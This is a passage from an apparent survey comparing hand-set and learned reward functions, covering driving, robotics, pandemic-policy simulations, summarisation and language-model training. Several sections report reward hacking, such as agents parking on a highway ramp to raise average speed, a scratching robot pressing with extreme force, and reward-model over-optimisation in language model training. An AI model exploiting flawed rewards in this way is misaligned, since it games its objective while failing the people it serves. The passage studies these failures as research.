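| Reward used in training | Hopper: average return | Reacher: average return |
|---|---|---|
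| Learned with Soft-TAC | 1,011 | −23.3 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 991 | −30.6 |
| True reward | 2,540 | −3.5 |

In Hopper, the learned rewards got the agent about 40% of the way to the score it reached with the true reward. Neither difference between the two losses was statistically significant, though the one in Reacher came close (p = 0.055).

Christiano and colleagues had nearly closed this gap nine years earlier, with fewer comparisons. The most important difference is probably that their contractors kept comparing new clips as the agent improved. The 2026 ratings were a fixed collection, so they couldn't cover behaviour that appears only once an agent optimises the reward model.

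Some of the gap may also come from the objective used for scoring. It includes the torque penalty that Christiano and colleagues had removed, and people who rate Hopper by how it moves can't take that penalty into account. We can't tell from the returns how much of the shortfall comes from the penalty and how much comes from behaviour that the raters would also have disliked.

### Lap times in Gran Turismo 7

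Muslimani and colleagues evaluated agents in Gran Turismo 7 with a measure separate from the designed reward, so a learned reward could outperform the designed one. They kept the simulator's existing reward function except for the weight on progress, which they fitted to lap-time comparisons between 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers. They then trained agents to drive all 552 cars in the game on a 13.6 km circuit.

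| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap time (seconds) | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.2 |
| Default, set by hand | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.0 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |

The weight learned with the Soft-TAC loss made the agents 5.3 seconds faster per lap than the hand-set default did, a clear improvement across six training runs. The weight learned with cross-entropy, the standard loss, made them slower than the default.

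Lap times were also the measure of success, so the experiment tested whether an algorithm could recover a known aim from noisy rankings and didn't involve anyone's taste in driving. It also compared the result with only one default value. A designer who cared only about speed might well have tried a progress weight of 5 or 10, but the study didn't include a designer who did this.

In a second experiment, the agents raced against 19 opponents while two weights were relearned at once, the reward for overtaking and the penalty for collisions. Both weights were 0.5 by default. The researchers ranked 79 recorded drives from aggressive to timid, using indicators such as collisions and trips off the track, and derived 118 comparisons from them.

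| Style and loss | Overtaking reward | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | about 0 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | about 0 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |

The aggressive Soft-TAC agents hit other cars and left the track significantly more often than agents trained on the default reward. They didn't attempt significantly more overtakes or finish in better positions, even though their reward for overtaking was more than five times as large. Muslimani and colleagues note that heavy contact can spin a car out and that cutting corners can slow it down. Without a collision penalty, the agents lost any advantage the larger overtaking reward might have given them. The timid agents behaved as intended, colliding less, attempting fewer overtakes and finishing further back.

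### What a wrong weight costs a more capable agent

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured the damage done by bad rewards. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks and scored the agents on the true reward. The proxies had three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy has the right features in the wrong proportions. A proxy with the wrong ontology measures a different quantity from the one intended, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity over too small an area.

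| Task | Kind of flaw | What was wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontology | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes |
| Pandemic | Weight | Too small a penalty for illness | No |
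| Pandemic | Ontology | Political cost of lockdowns left out | Yes |
| Atari Riverraid | Weight | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Atari Riverraid | Ontology | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Ontology | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes |

Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five other flaws. If this held generally, relearning the weights on a designer's features would fix the less dangerous flaws. But the researchers invented these proxies and decided how far to distort each weight, so the proportions don't show how often real mistakes matter.

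The conclusions in the table also depend on how hard the agent optimises. Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000. When they trained the Riverraid agent for longer on the misweighted proxy, its true reward rose at first and then fell. A wrong weight can therefore look harmless in the short trial runs that designers use for tuning.

With four of the five harmful proxies, the damage came suddenly. For example, in one traffic task, the agent controls some cars on a ramp that joins a busy highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer slowed down, but the cars on the ramp sat still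 and the average commute became much longer.

In the pandemic task, larger agents tightened restrictions early, before infections were visibly rising. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy scored very well on the proxy reward. It scored badly on the true reward, which also counted the political damage from imposing rules before people could see a reason for them.

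Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between a run's proxy reward and its true reward in three of the four cases they checked, but some of those proxies still did harm. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

Three of Pan's four tasks later became a test of whether preferences can mend a designed reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn only a correction to it:

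repaired reward = proxy + g

Here g is a neural network that takes in a single step of behaviour and outputs an amount to add or subtract. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward. In the first round, g is zero, so this is the designer's proxy.
2. Record k runs of that policy and k runs of a reference policy, which need not be good. For the pandemic task, the reference policy imitated restrictions that governments had really imposed.
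3. Compare each run of one policy with each run of the other, which gives k² comparisons.
4. Fit g again to all the comparisons collected so far.

Comparing the trained policy with a reference policy is meant to expose what the agent is exploiting. If the trained policy parks every car on the ramp and the reference policy drives roughly like a person, a rater will see the difference immediately. Comparing two runs of the trained policy might not expose the problem, because both could show parked cars.

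The other new part is the loss:

loss = L + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over pairs the proxy ranked correctly + λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over pairs it ranked wrongly

L is the usual cross-entropy loss, applied to the repaired reward, and g of a run is the discounted sum of the corrections in it. The second term discourages changes where the proxy already agreed with the rater. The third term penalises corrections to the preferred run, so it favours lowering the other run's reward over raising the preferred run's. For example, the CARLA reward in the driving audit gave about 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. If a rater prefers the parked car, an algorithm can fix the order by subtracting more than 501 from the crash or adding more than 501 to parking. The second repair would teach the car to stay parked, and the third term discourages it.

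Both extra terms assume that designers usually err by rewarding something undesirable too much, as with the boat that circled for targets. The method weakens both terms as it collects more pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, so the comparisons can override the assumption where it is wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, and on a small grid where a robot has to water tomatoes. A program generated all the comparisons from the true reward, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model.

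| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Comparisons per round | Length of each record compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 | 192 days |
| Insulin | Counts the cost of treatment instead of health | 1,521 | Up to about a week |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | 361 | 300 steps |
| Tomatoes | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 | 100 steps |

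The insulin row shows how much these experiments depend on which reward the researchers choose as the true one. Pan and colleagues had treated the cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the flawed proxy, taking the point of view of a patient who struggles to pay. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues swapped the two, so a policy that counts as reward hacking in one study is close to the intended behavior in the other.

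The researchers averaged results over three training runs and rescaled them so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. They compared their method with alternatives that included learning a reward from scratch with the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, and keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy. After two rounds of repair, their method scored well above every alternative on three of the four tasks and tied with learning from scratch on the traffic task. By the end, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and the policies trained on them outperformed the reference policies on each task. This still held when the reference policy was an untrained network.

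The tomato grid shows why starting from scratch was harder. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. In many of the 1,800 comparisons, the run with more tomato visits was preferred, and the algorithm that started from scratch learned to reward every step into a tomato square. As a result, the agent stayed at one tomato. The designer's proxy already had the first-visit rule right and was wrong only about the sprinkler, so the repair algorithm had much less to learn.

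But a proxy alone wasn't enough. An earlier method from Cao and colleagues also adds a learned correction to a proxy, but it uses the ordinary loss and compares only runs of the current policy. On the tomato grid, its agent headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Runs that visited more of those three tomatoes won their comparisons, so the correction raised the reward for that corner, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their own method with the ordinary loss, it was less stable and scored lower on all four tasks.

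These results make a fairly good case for treating hand-set and learned rewards as complements. The benchmark suits the idea, though, because in the pandemic and tomato tasks the proxy is the true reward with one term missing or added. The researchers also tried proxies that err in the other direction, by giving too little reward to good behaviour, and report that repair still did best.

It is unclear whether people could supply enough comparisons, since two rounds of the pandemic task take 12,482. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two very short clips. At five seconds each, the comparisons would take 17 hours, but a rater here would have to compare two half-year histories of lockdowns and infections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many judgements from experts would have been prohibitively expensive. The repairs also may not last. When the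 researchers trained agents on the repaired insulin reward for longer than they had during the repair, performance eventually got worse. Longer training did no harm on the pandemic and traffic tasks.

### Learning weights from imagined runs

All these methods except the fits to recorded data need a trained agent to produce new runs for comparison, which may be slow or, with real patients, dangerous. Having a language model write the reward function only partly avoids this, because systems that do so, such as Eureka (2023), usually then train an agent on that reward and revise the code based on how the agent behaves.

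*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) proposes a method that needs no runs, called Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). Language models choose the features, and comparisons set the weights.

The first stage is a scripted conversation between two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and the code that defines what the agent can observe. They list objectives people might have, drop any that can't be measured from the observations, and write each remaining one as a feature, which is a short Python function. For the pandemic task, the features might include the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the current rules. The models also estimate the lowest and highest total each feature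 could reach over a whole run.

The second stage learns the weights from comparisons between imagined trajectories. Each imagined trajectory is a list of feature totals drawn at random from the estimated ranges, with no states or actions behind it. The algorithm generates many of these and picks the pair it is most uncertain about, given the comparisons so far. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. A labeller picks the better one, the algorithm updates the weights, and the cycle repeats.

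Comparing pairs of runs turns the designer's question of how much of one thing to trade for another into a series of concrete choices. Suppose run A has 1 unit of critical illness and 150 units of lockdown, and run B has 2 and 50. If the labeller prefers A, then the extra unit of illness in B must be worse than the extra 100 units of lockdown in A. The next comparison might be between one extra unit of illness and 200 extra units of lockdown. Each answer narrows the range of possible exchange rates.

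The algorithm can fit the weights in two ways. One uses the Bradley–Terry model with cross-entropy. The other assumes the labels contain no mistakes and finds any set of weights that scores every preferred run above the alternative by a small margin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the second more suitable when a language model provides the labels.

The experiments tested EARS on Pan's pandemic, insulin and highway tasks, with two true rewards for each, and measured success by TAC on 500 real runs. The rival method asked a language model to write the whole reward function, including the weights. In the most generous version, the model received a detailed description of the true reward, including its exchange rates. In the pandemic task, for instance, one more percentage point of critical cases was as bad as the strictest level of lockdown. EARS gave the same description to a language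 model that labelled imagined pairs.

| True reward | TAC, reward written directly | TAC, EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | about 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway, speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway, average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

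If there are no ties, a TAC of 0.21 means the written insulin reward ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, while 0.84 means 92%. Asking the model to write the reward worked well when the true reward was simple, such as average speed, but poorly when several terms had to be balanced, even though the description stated the balance. In the pandemic task, one extra term, for tightening the rules while infections are low, lowered the written reward's score from moderate to no better than chance.

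Neither method did well on the highway reward for speed and safe distances. With a vaguer description, like one a careful official might write, EARS scored about zero on that reward and the directly written reward scored 0.27. On both insulin rewards, EARS still outscored the directly written reward with the vaguer description.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced the language model's labels with 2,000 noisy labels derived from the true reward. TAC was then 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards, 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin ones, and 0.90 on average highway speed. These figures may be somewhat inflated. The true reward can't be computed for imagined runs because they have no real states, so the researchers used a substitute that scores feature totals. They fitted it to the ranking of the same 500 runs that they later used to measure TAC. The results from the language model's labels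 don't have this problem.

The results depended heavily on the features. When the researchers skipped the first stage and sampled imagined runs from the hundreds of raw observations in the pandemic task, the reward fitted to 2,000 labels no longer ranked real runs usefully. Most of the raw variables were unrelated to any objective, and the algorithm wasted its questions on them. EARS is therefore evidence for learning the weights once a person or language model has found a short list of sensible features.

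No agent trained on an EARS reward in these tests, because training would have taken a lot of computation. In Pan's experiments, agents exploited proxies that went up and down with the true reward on most runs, which is a reason for caution. A TAC of 0.84 leaves one pair of runs in twelve in the wrong order, and a capable agent could learn to produce the misranked runs. No people took part either, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether a doctor or an official could sensibly choose between two lists of totals, some of which describe impossible epidemics.

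## Experiments in which people judge the behaviour

A score on a known objective shows whether an agent has learned that objective, but to find out whether people like the agent's behaviour, researchers have to show it to them. Ideally, they would train one policy on hand-set weights and another on learned weights, with the same features in both rewards. People who had supplied none of the training comparisons would then watch both policies, without knowing which was which, and say which they preferred. None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

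Experiments in which people judge the behaviour are rare, mainly because people's time costs much more than computing a score from a formula. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), for example, covers about 1,500 automated searches for a reward function, in which more than 50,000 policies were trained, but two people rated only 257 clips. Ratings are also harder to compare between studies than computed scores, because they depend on who gives them and on the exact question.

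### The backflip of 2017

Christiano and colleagues wanted to show that their method could teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. In one example, they taught Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. The researchers themselves answered about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the move.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of this work, sets the result against a reward function that the team spent two hours writing:

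reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Joint effort is larger when the joints push hard in the direction they are already moving. Hopper also learned to backflip with this reward, but the team found the backflips "a lot less elegant".

The formula has no term for landing upright, whereas the reward model received everything the robot could observe. The difference in results may come from that missing term rather than from the weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The researchers also supplied the comparisons, wrote the formula and judged the outcome, so the backflip is better evidence that learning from preferences can work than that it beats careful design.

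Christiano and colleagues taught two other new behaviours in the same way, but did not compare the results with a hand-written reward. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it. Enduro's score rewards overtaking, so an agent that stayed level perfectly would score poorly.

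### Robot hands that move more like human ones

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected many more judgements in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*. Their 20 simulated tasks were mostly for a pair of robot hands, such as catching objects, twisting off a bottle cap and opening doors. Each task had an engineered reward, typically a weighted sum of the hands' distance from the places they should grip, the object's distance from its target and a penalty for large actions. Policies trained on such rewards can complete a task while moving the hands strangely, for example by twisting the fingers around each other.

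The researchers trained ten policies per task, with an extra term in the training objective to stop them all behaving alike. Five people then watched pairs of videos of the same task and picked the more human-like one, or said they weren't sure. They gave 1,000 answers per round, each taking 10 to 20 seconds.

One reward model learned from the answers for all the tasks. Its inputs covered about a third of a second and included only the finger joints' positions and the commands sent to them. It had no information about the object or the goal, because the researchers wanted a general measure of natural hand movement that would carry over to new tasks. They added its output to the engineered reward and continued training the policies:

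new reward = engineered reward + α × c × reward model's output

Here c is the average size of the engineered reward, and α is the weight on the learned term, which the researchers set by hand. They ran four rounds of this process on 17 tasks, after dropping three that the policies struggled to complete. The same five people then compared the tuned policies with the original ones, making 500 comparisons for each row of this table.

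| Comparison | Tuned policy more human-like | Original policy more human-like | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% |
| After four rounds | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% |
| After four rounds, on four new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% |

After one round, the difference between the tuned and original policies was small enough to be chance. After four rounds, the tuned policy won 73% of the comparisons in which the labellers had a preference, and 66% on tasks not used to train the reward model. It did better on 15 of the 17 original tasks. In a task with a pen, the labellers chose it 74% of the time and never chose the original. The two policies tied on one of the catching tasks, and the original did slightly better on a task of grasping and placing an object. There were only about 30 comparisons per task, so the smaller differences mean little.

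The tuned policies also succeeded less often on the original tasks, averaging 47% compared with 55% before tuning, though their success rate on the new tasks barely changed (47% and 48%). Ding and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Someone who wants a bottle opened might prefer the policy that succeeds more often, but the labellers judged only which movement looked more human, so we don't know whether they would have accepted more failures in return.

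The same people trained the reward model and judged the results, so the study shows that the model captured their taste, which other people may not share. It also doesn't compare a learned reward alone with a designed one, because the tuned policies used both. Like the repair experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the study supports adding a learned correction to a designed reward that leaves something out.

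Ding and colleagues tried to get smoother movement from hand-set weights alone. They added penalties for torque and energy use to the engineered reward, with weights of 0.01 and 0.02, scaled to the size of each task's reward. On the four tasks where they tested this, average success fell from 71% to 45%, while the policies tuned with the reward model averaged 69%. With the penalties, the hands never got the bottle cap off, because the fingers stayed almost straight. In the researchers' own judgement, the hands still moved unnaturally in the other three tasks.

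This was a weak comparison, though, because a designer who saw success with the bottle cap drop from 63% to zero would have lowered the penalties and trained again. The stiff fingers also suggest that a person's idea of natural movement involves more than low torque and low energy use. If so, no weights on those two features would capture it.

### Driving weights learned from a human driver

In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) kept the features the same and changed only the weights. They learned the weights from demonstrations (recordings of a person driving) rather than comparisons, so their evidence is about inferred weights in general.

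Their software plans a car's path by generating about 4,000 candidate trajectories at a time and scoring each with a weighted sum of 12 features. These include acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), the difference from the target speed, and closeness to the kerb and the lane centre. Here the features count against a trajectory, so a larger weight means a larger penalty. A motion-planning expert had already tuned the weights by hand.

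The learning method assumes that the driver was more likely to choose a trajectory the lower its total cost:

Pr(trajectory) = exp(−w·φ) / Σ exp(−w·φ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates. With only two candidates, this would be the Bradley–Terry model, so one recorded drive works rather like a choice of one trajectory over thousands of others. Fitting raises the weight on a feature if its average is higher in the trajectories to which the model assigns high probability than in the human's. For instance, if those trajectories are jerkier than the person's driving, the penalty for jerk goes up.

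Rosbach and colleagues then measured how far the planner's chosen path was from the human's on test sections of road. When they started from the expert's weights, learning reduced the average distance by 22% on straight sections and 4% on curvy ones. When they started from random weights, learning reduced it by 73% and 43%, but random weights are much easier to improve on.

The researchers conclude that the learned weights outperformed the expert's, but the test favoured the learned weights. It measured distance from human driving, which was close to what the algorithm was designed to reduce, whereas the expert had tuned one set of weights for driving in general. The algorithm also learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads. Even with these advantages, the learned weights did only slightly better on curves.

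Nobody rode in the car and rated the journey, and passengers may prefer a calmer ride than their own driving would give them. Object recognition was also switched off during the drives, so the test did not cover behaviour around other road users. However, the planner chose only among trajectories that met separate constraints, and the weights determined the style of driving within those limits. The weights were therefore not solely responsible for safety, unlike those in many of the published rewards that Knox and colleagues audited.

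### High scores for strange walking

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes human ratings, although none of its rewards were fitted to people's comparisons. The researchers, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, built a benchmark, BIRD, for methods that, like Eureka, use a language model to automate iterative reward design. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward in the main experiments.

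Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and the researchers observe that later revisions mainly adjust the weights. They suggest this is one reason additional rounds help less and less. R*, one of the six published methods they compared, refits the numbers in its rewards to comparisons made by programs that a language model wrote, but it had no consistent advantage on the benchmark scores.

The simulated environments also came with designed rewards, which the researchers call reference rewards. The language model was never given these, but most of the methods used them, or a signal of task success, to choose which of the model's attempts to keep. For a humanoid robot learning to walk, the reference reward multiplies terms for upright posture, a speed of about 1 metre per second and low effort.

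Two of the researchers rated clips to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They used five-point scales for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). The clips came in random order, and the raters knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip.

The humanoid robot had to walk in one task and crawl in the other. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Some of the nine made the robot flail wildly. Across the two tasks, raters gave the lowest possible score in 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings, and they were highly confident of every rating.

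Reinforcement learning sometimes finds odd policies, so the researchers checked whether the reference reward itself was at fault. They wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as high on the reference reward as the trained policies. The reference reward therefore does not describe walking or crawling, regardless of which algorithm trains on it.

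The result is fairly strong evidence against these two hand-written objectives. Two raters, both of them the researchers themselves, would be too few to settle a subtle question of taste, but most people would probably agree that hopping backwards is a strange way to walk. The result doesn't show that learned rewards would have produced a better walk, because the researchers didn't train any robot on human comparisons.

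Movement that scored high could also look natural. Across the study, the raters gave high completion scores to 75 clips and found only 11 of those unnatural. In simple tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, their ratings followed the benchmark scores closely.

### What raters agree on and what they can see

The raters agreed with each other more about whether a robot had done its task than about how naturally it had moved. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two sets of ratings put the clips in the same order.

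| Comparison | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| One rater and the other | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| A rater's first and second viewing of a clip | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Raters and the benchmark score | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The size of the difference in agreement between the raters is uncertain. The figures come from only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, and the raters actually gave identical scores slightly more often for naturalness (53% of clips) than for completion (42%). But the direction of the difference fits the study of robot hands, where about half the time people couldn't say which of two movements looked more human.

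If people disagree about naturalness, a reward model fitted to their pooled answers averages their tastes and may give none of them what they wanted. Hand-set weights don't avoid this problem, since they usually reflect the taste of one designer or team.

Raters can also be wrong about things they can't see. The correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 on the simple robot-arm tasks, 0.36 on tasks in which a robot helps a person with daily care, and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. The two low correlations have different explanations. On the care tasks, the raters' average score was higher than the benchmark's (0.45 against 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1), because the clips often didn't show whether the tool was touching the person, which the benchmark's formula took into account. On the humanoid tasks, their average was lower (0.10 against 0.33), because the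 formula gave credit for movement that they didn't regard as walking or crawling.

A vision-language model, which can interpret images, would be a cheaper judge than people. When Claude Opus 5 rated completion, its ratings of poor policies were as close to the benchmark score as human ratings. On high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42 on the same scale, compared with about 0.23 for people. It was therefore least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones, which matters most late in a search.

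### The robot that scratched too hard

One of the care tasks comes from *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulations for research on assistive robots. In this task, a robot has to scratch an itch on a person's arm by pressing with a force of 3 newtons while moving at 0.1 metres per second. In the BIRD experiments, one policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers cite an international standard for robots that work alongside people and conclude that this would cause severe pain.

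The reference reward includes a term for contact force, but a brief spike may barely reduce the total reward if the robot loses only the scratching reward for those few moments and presses correctly the rest of the time. The simulator may also exaggerate the force, since it models the arm and the robot as rigid shapes to save computation. Even so, a reward that allows such a spike in simulation would be a poor guide for a robot that touches patients.

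The policy also scored badly on Assistax's "human preference reward". Hinckeldey and colleagues wrote this reward by hand rather than inferring it from human judgements. It has three components: a preferred range of contact force, a preferred range of speed, and a penalty for each new contact after the first touch, which discourages poking. Each component has a weight that sets its share of a fixed budget. The budget is 40–50% of the most reward the robot can earn in one step. For example, if force has a weight of 2 and the others have weights of 1, force gets half the budget.

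Hinckeldey and colleagues varied their simulated patients' preferences by drawing 610 combinations at random from a range they had chosen. They modelled their tasks on *Assistive Gym* (2019), an earlier set of simulations whose human preference reward is also a weighted sum of written penalties, such as one for applying force in the wrong place.

One designed reward therefore detected the dangerous scratch that another had allowed. Raters who saw only a video could easily have missed it, and so could a reward learned from their comparisons. Christiano's team had a similar problem in 2017 with a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI reports that the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. People judging the scratching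 robot would need similar help, such as a force reading beside the video.

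## Language model training with written metrics, rules, rubrics and reward models

Text is well suited to asking people which reward function led to better behaviour, because a reader can see every word a language model writes, whereas a video may not show how hard a robot presses on someone's arm. Researchers were already making such comparisons with summaries in 2019.

### Summaries trained on word overlap

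At the time, the usual reward for training a summariser by reinforcement learning was ROUGE, a family of hand-written metrics that count how many words, or short runs of words, a summary shares with a human-written reference summary.

Counting the words a summary shares with a reference is a poor way to compare their meaning. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes an article in which the boxer Pacquiao promised to be on time, after Mayweather had been late for a workout. A summariser wrongly attributed the promise to Mayweather. Suppose the reference summary was "Pacquiao has promised to be on time". The false sentence "Mayweather has promised to be on time" shares six of its seven words, while the true sentence "The Filipino boxer says he won't be late" shares only "be".

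ROUGE ranks summarisation systems fairly reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles, but it does badly at scoring individual summaries, which reinforcement learning needs it to do reliably. Böhm and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE, and people rated only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good to be good.

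They then fitted a neural reward model to the same ratings, using the Bradley–Terry model and cross-entropy loss. The reward model takes the article and the summary as input and needs no reference summary. On held-out summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings, and 56% of the summaries it picked were good.

The same summariser was trained once with each reward to see whether a better reward led to better summaries. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

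| Reward used in training | Average human rating | Articles on which it had the higher rating | ROUGE-L score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 1.75 | 15% | 38.5 |
| Learned from ratings | 2.20 | 75% | 37.5 |

The summariser trained on ROUGE got the higher ROUGE score, but readers preferred the other summariser. Six of its summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the other's.

The sample was small, at twenty articles, but the difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The version with the learned reward also had a rule that stopped it from writing much more than the reference length, so the reward was not quite the only difference. But unlike in the backflip and robot-hand studies, the people who judged the result had not supplied the training ratings, which came from an earlier project's crowd workers.

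In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To compare ROUGE with their reward models, they drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from one language model and kept the summary that each method scored highest. People compared these with human-written summaries. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward models. The researchers did not train a policy on ROUGE, but the comparison isolates the effect of the scoring rule well because all the candidates came from the same model.

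ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched people's choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human examples. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models matched them 62% of the time. The larger reward model also scored the original summary higher than a version with the participants' roles swapped 97% of the time, so it would probably have caught the error about Mayweather.

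The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time.

The study's best-known result compares training on human feedback with training by imitation, so it is not evidence about ROUGE. People preferred summaries from a small model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size.

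Training with a reward model still involved a hand-set weight. The full reward was

R = r − β log(π(summary) / π₀(summary))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the policy writes the summary, and π₀ is the probability that the model would have written it before this training. If training has made a summary e¹⁰ times as likely, the logarithm is 10, and the final policies' β of 0.05 subtracts 0.5 from the reward. This penalty keeps the policy's summaries similar to those used to train the reward model. When β was too small, people eventually judged the summaries to be worse while the predicted preference kept rising, a failure known as over-optimisation.

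These studies provide good evidence for preferring learned rewards to ROUGE, but ROUGE is a very weak baseline. Even if a designer changed the relative weights of single-word and word-pair matches, no feature would measure whether the summary is true.

### Rules for tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check whether an answer is right. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes scoring answers with rules wherever they apply and with a trained reward model elsewhere, such as in creative writing. The company chose rules because they are hard to manipulate.

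*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the rewards behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason through problems:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

For a maths problem, the language model must put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the known answer. For a programming problem, a compiler and a set of test cases check the code. The format reward depends only on whether the response follows the required layout. This reward and the reward for correct answers have equal weight.

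Equal weights cause little trouble here because, unlike a car's speed and safety, the right answer and the right layout don't conflict. If each is worth 1, a correct, well-formatted response earns 2 and a wrong one in the same format earns 1. The layout is also easy to learn. In a similar project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After that, nearly every response earned the reward, so it no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. The survey also reports that nobody had rigorously tested whether format rewards help.

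DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a long training run gives the policy many chances to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. A program that checks whether a numerical answer matches the correct one is much harder to exploit.

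Rules also have gaps. For instance, a strict text comparison would reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". The survey reports that ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 uses a language model to check answers in awkward cases. This accepts more ways of writing a correct answer, but it makes the reward depend on a neural network again.

The success of these rules shows that a designed reward can work well when the designer can measure the outcome directly, as with winning at Dota 2. It doesn't show how to reward a clear explanation, since a response can give the right number with reasoning that no reader can follow.

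### Written rules with fitted weights

OpenAI combined written rules with a learned reward to teach a chatbot which requests to refuse and how. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness alone. They then added a weighted sum:

total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

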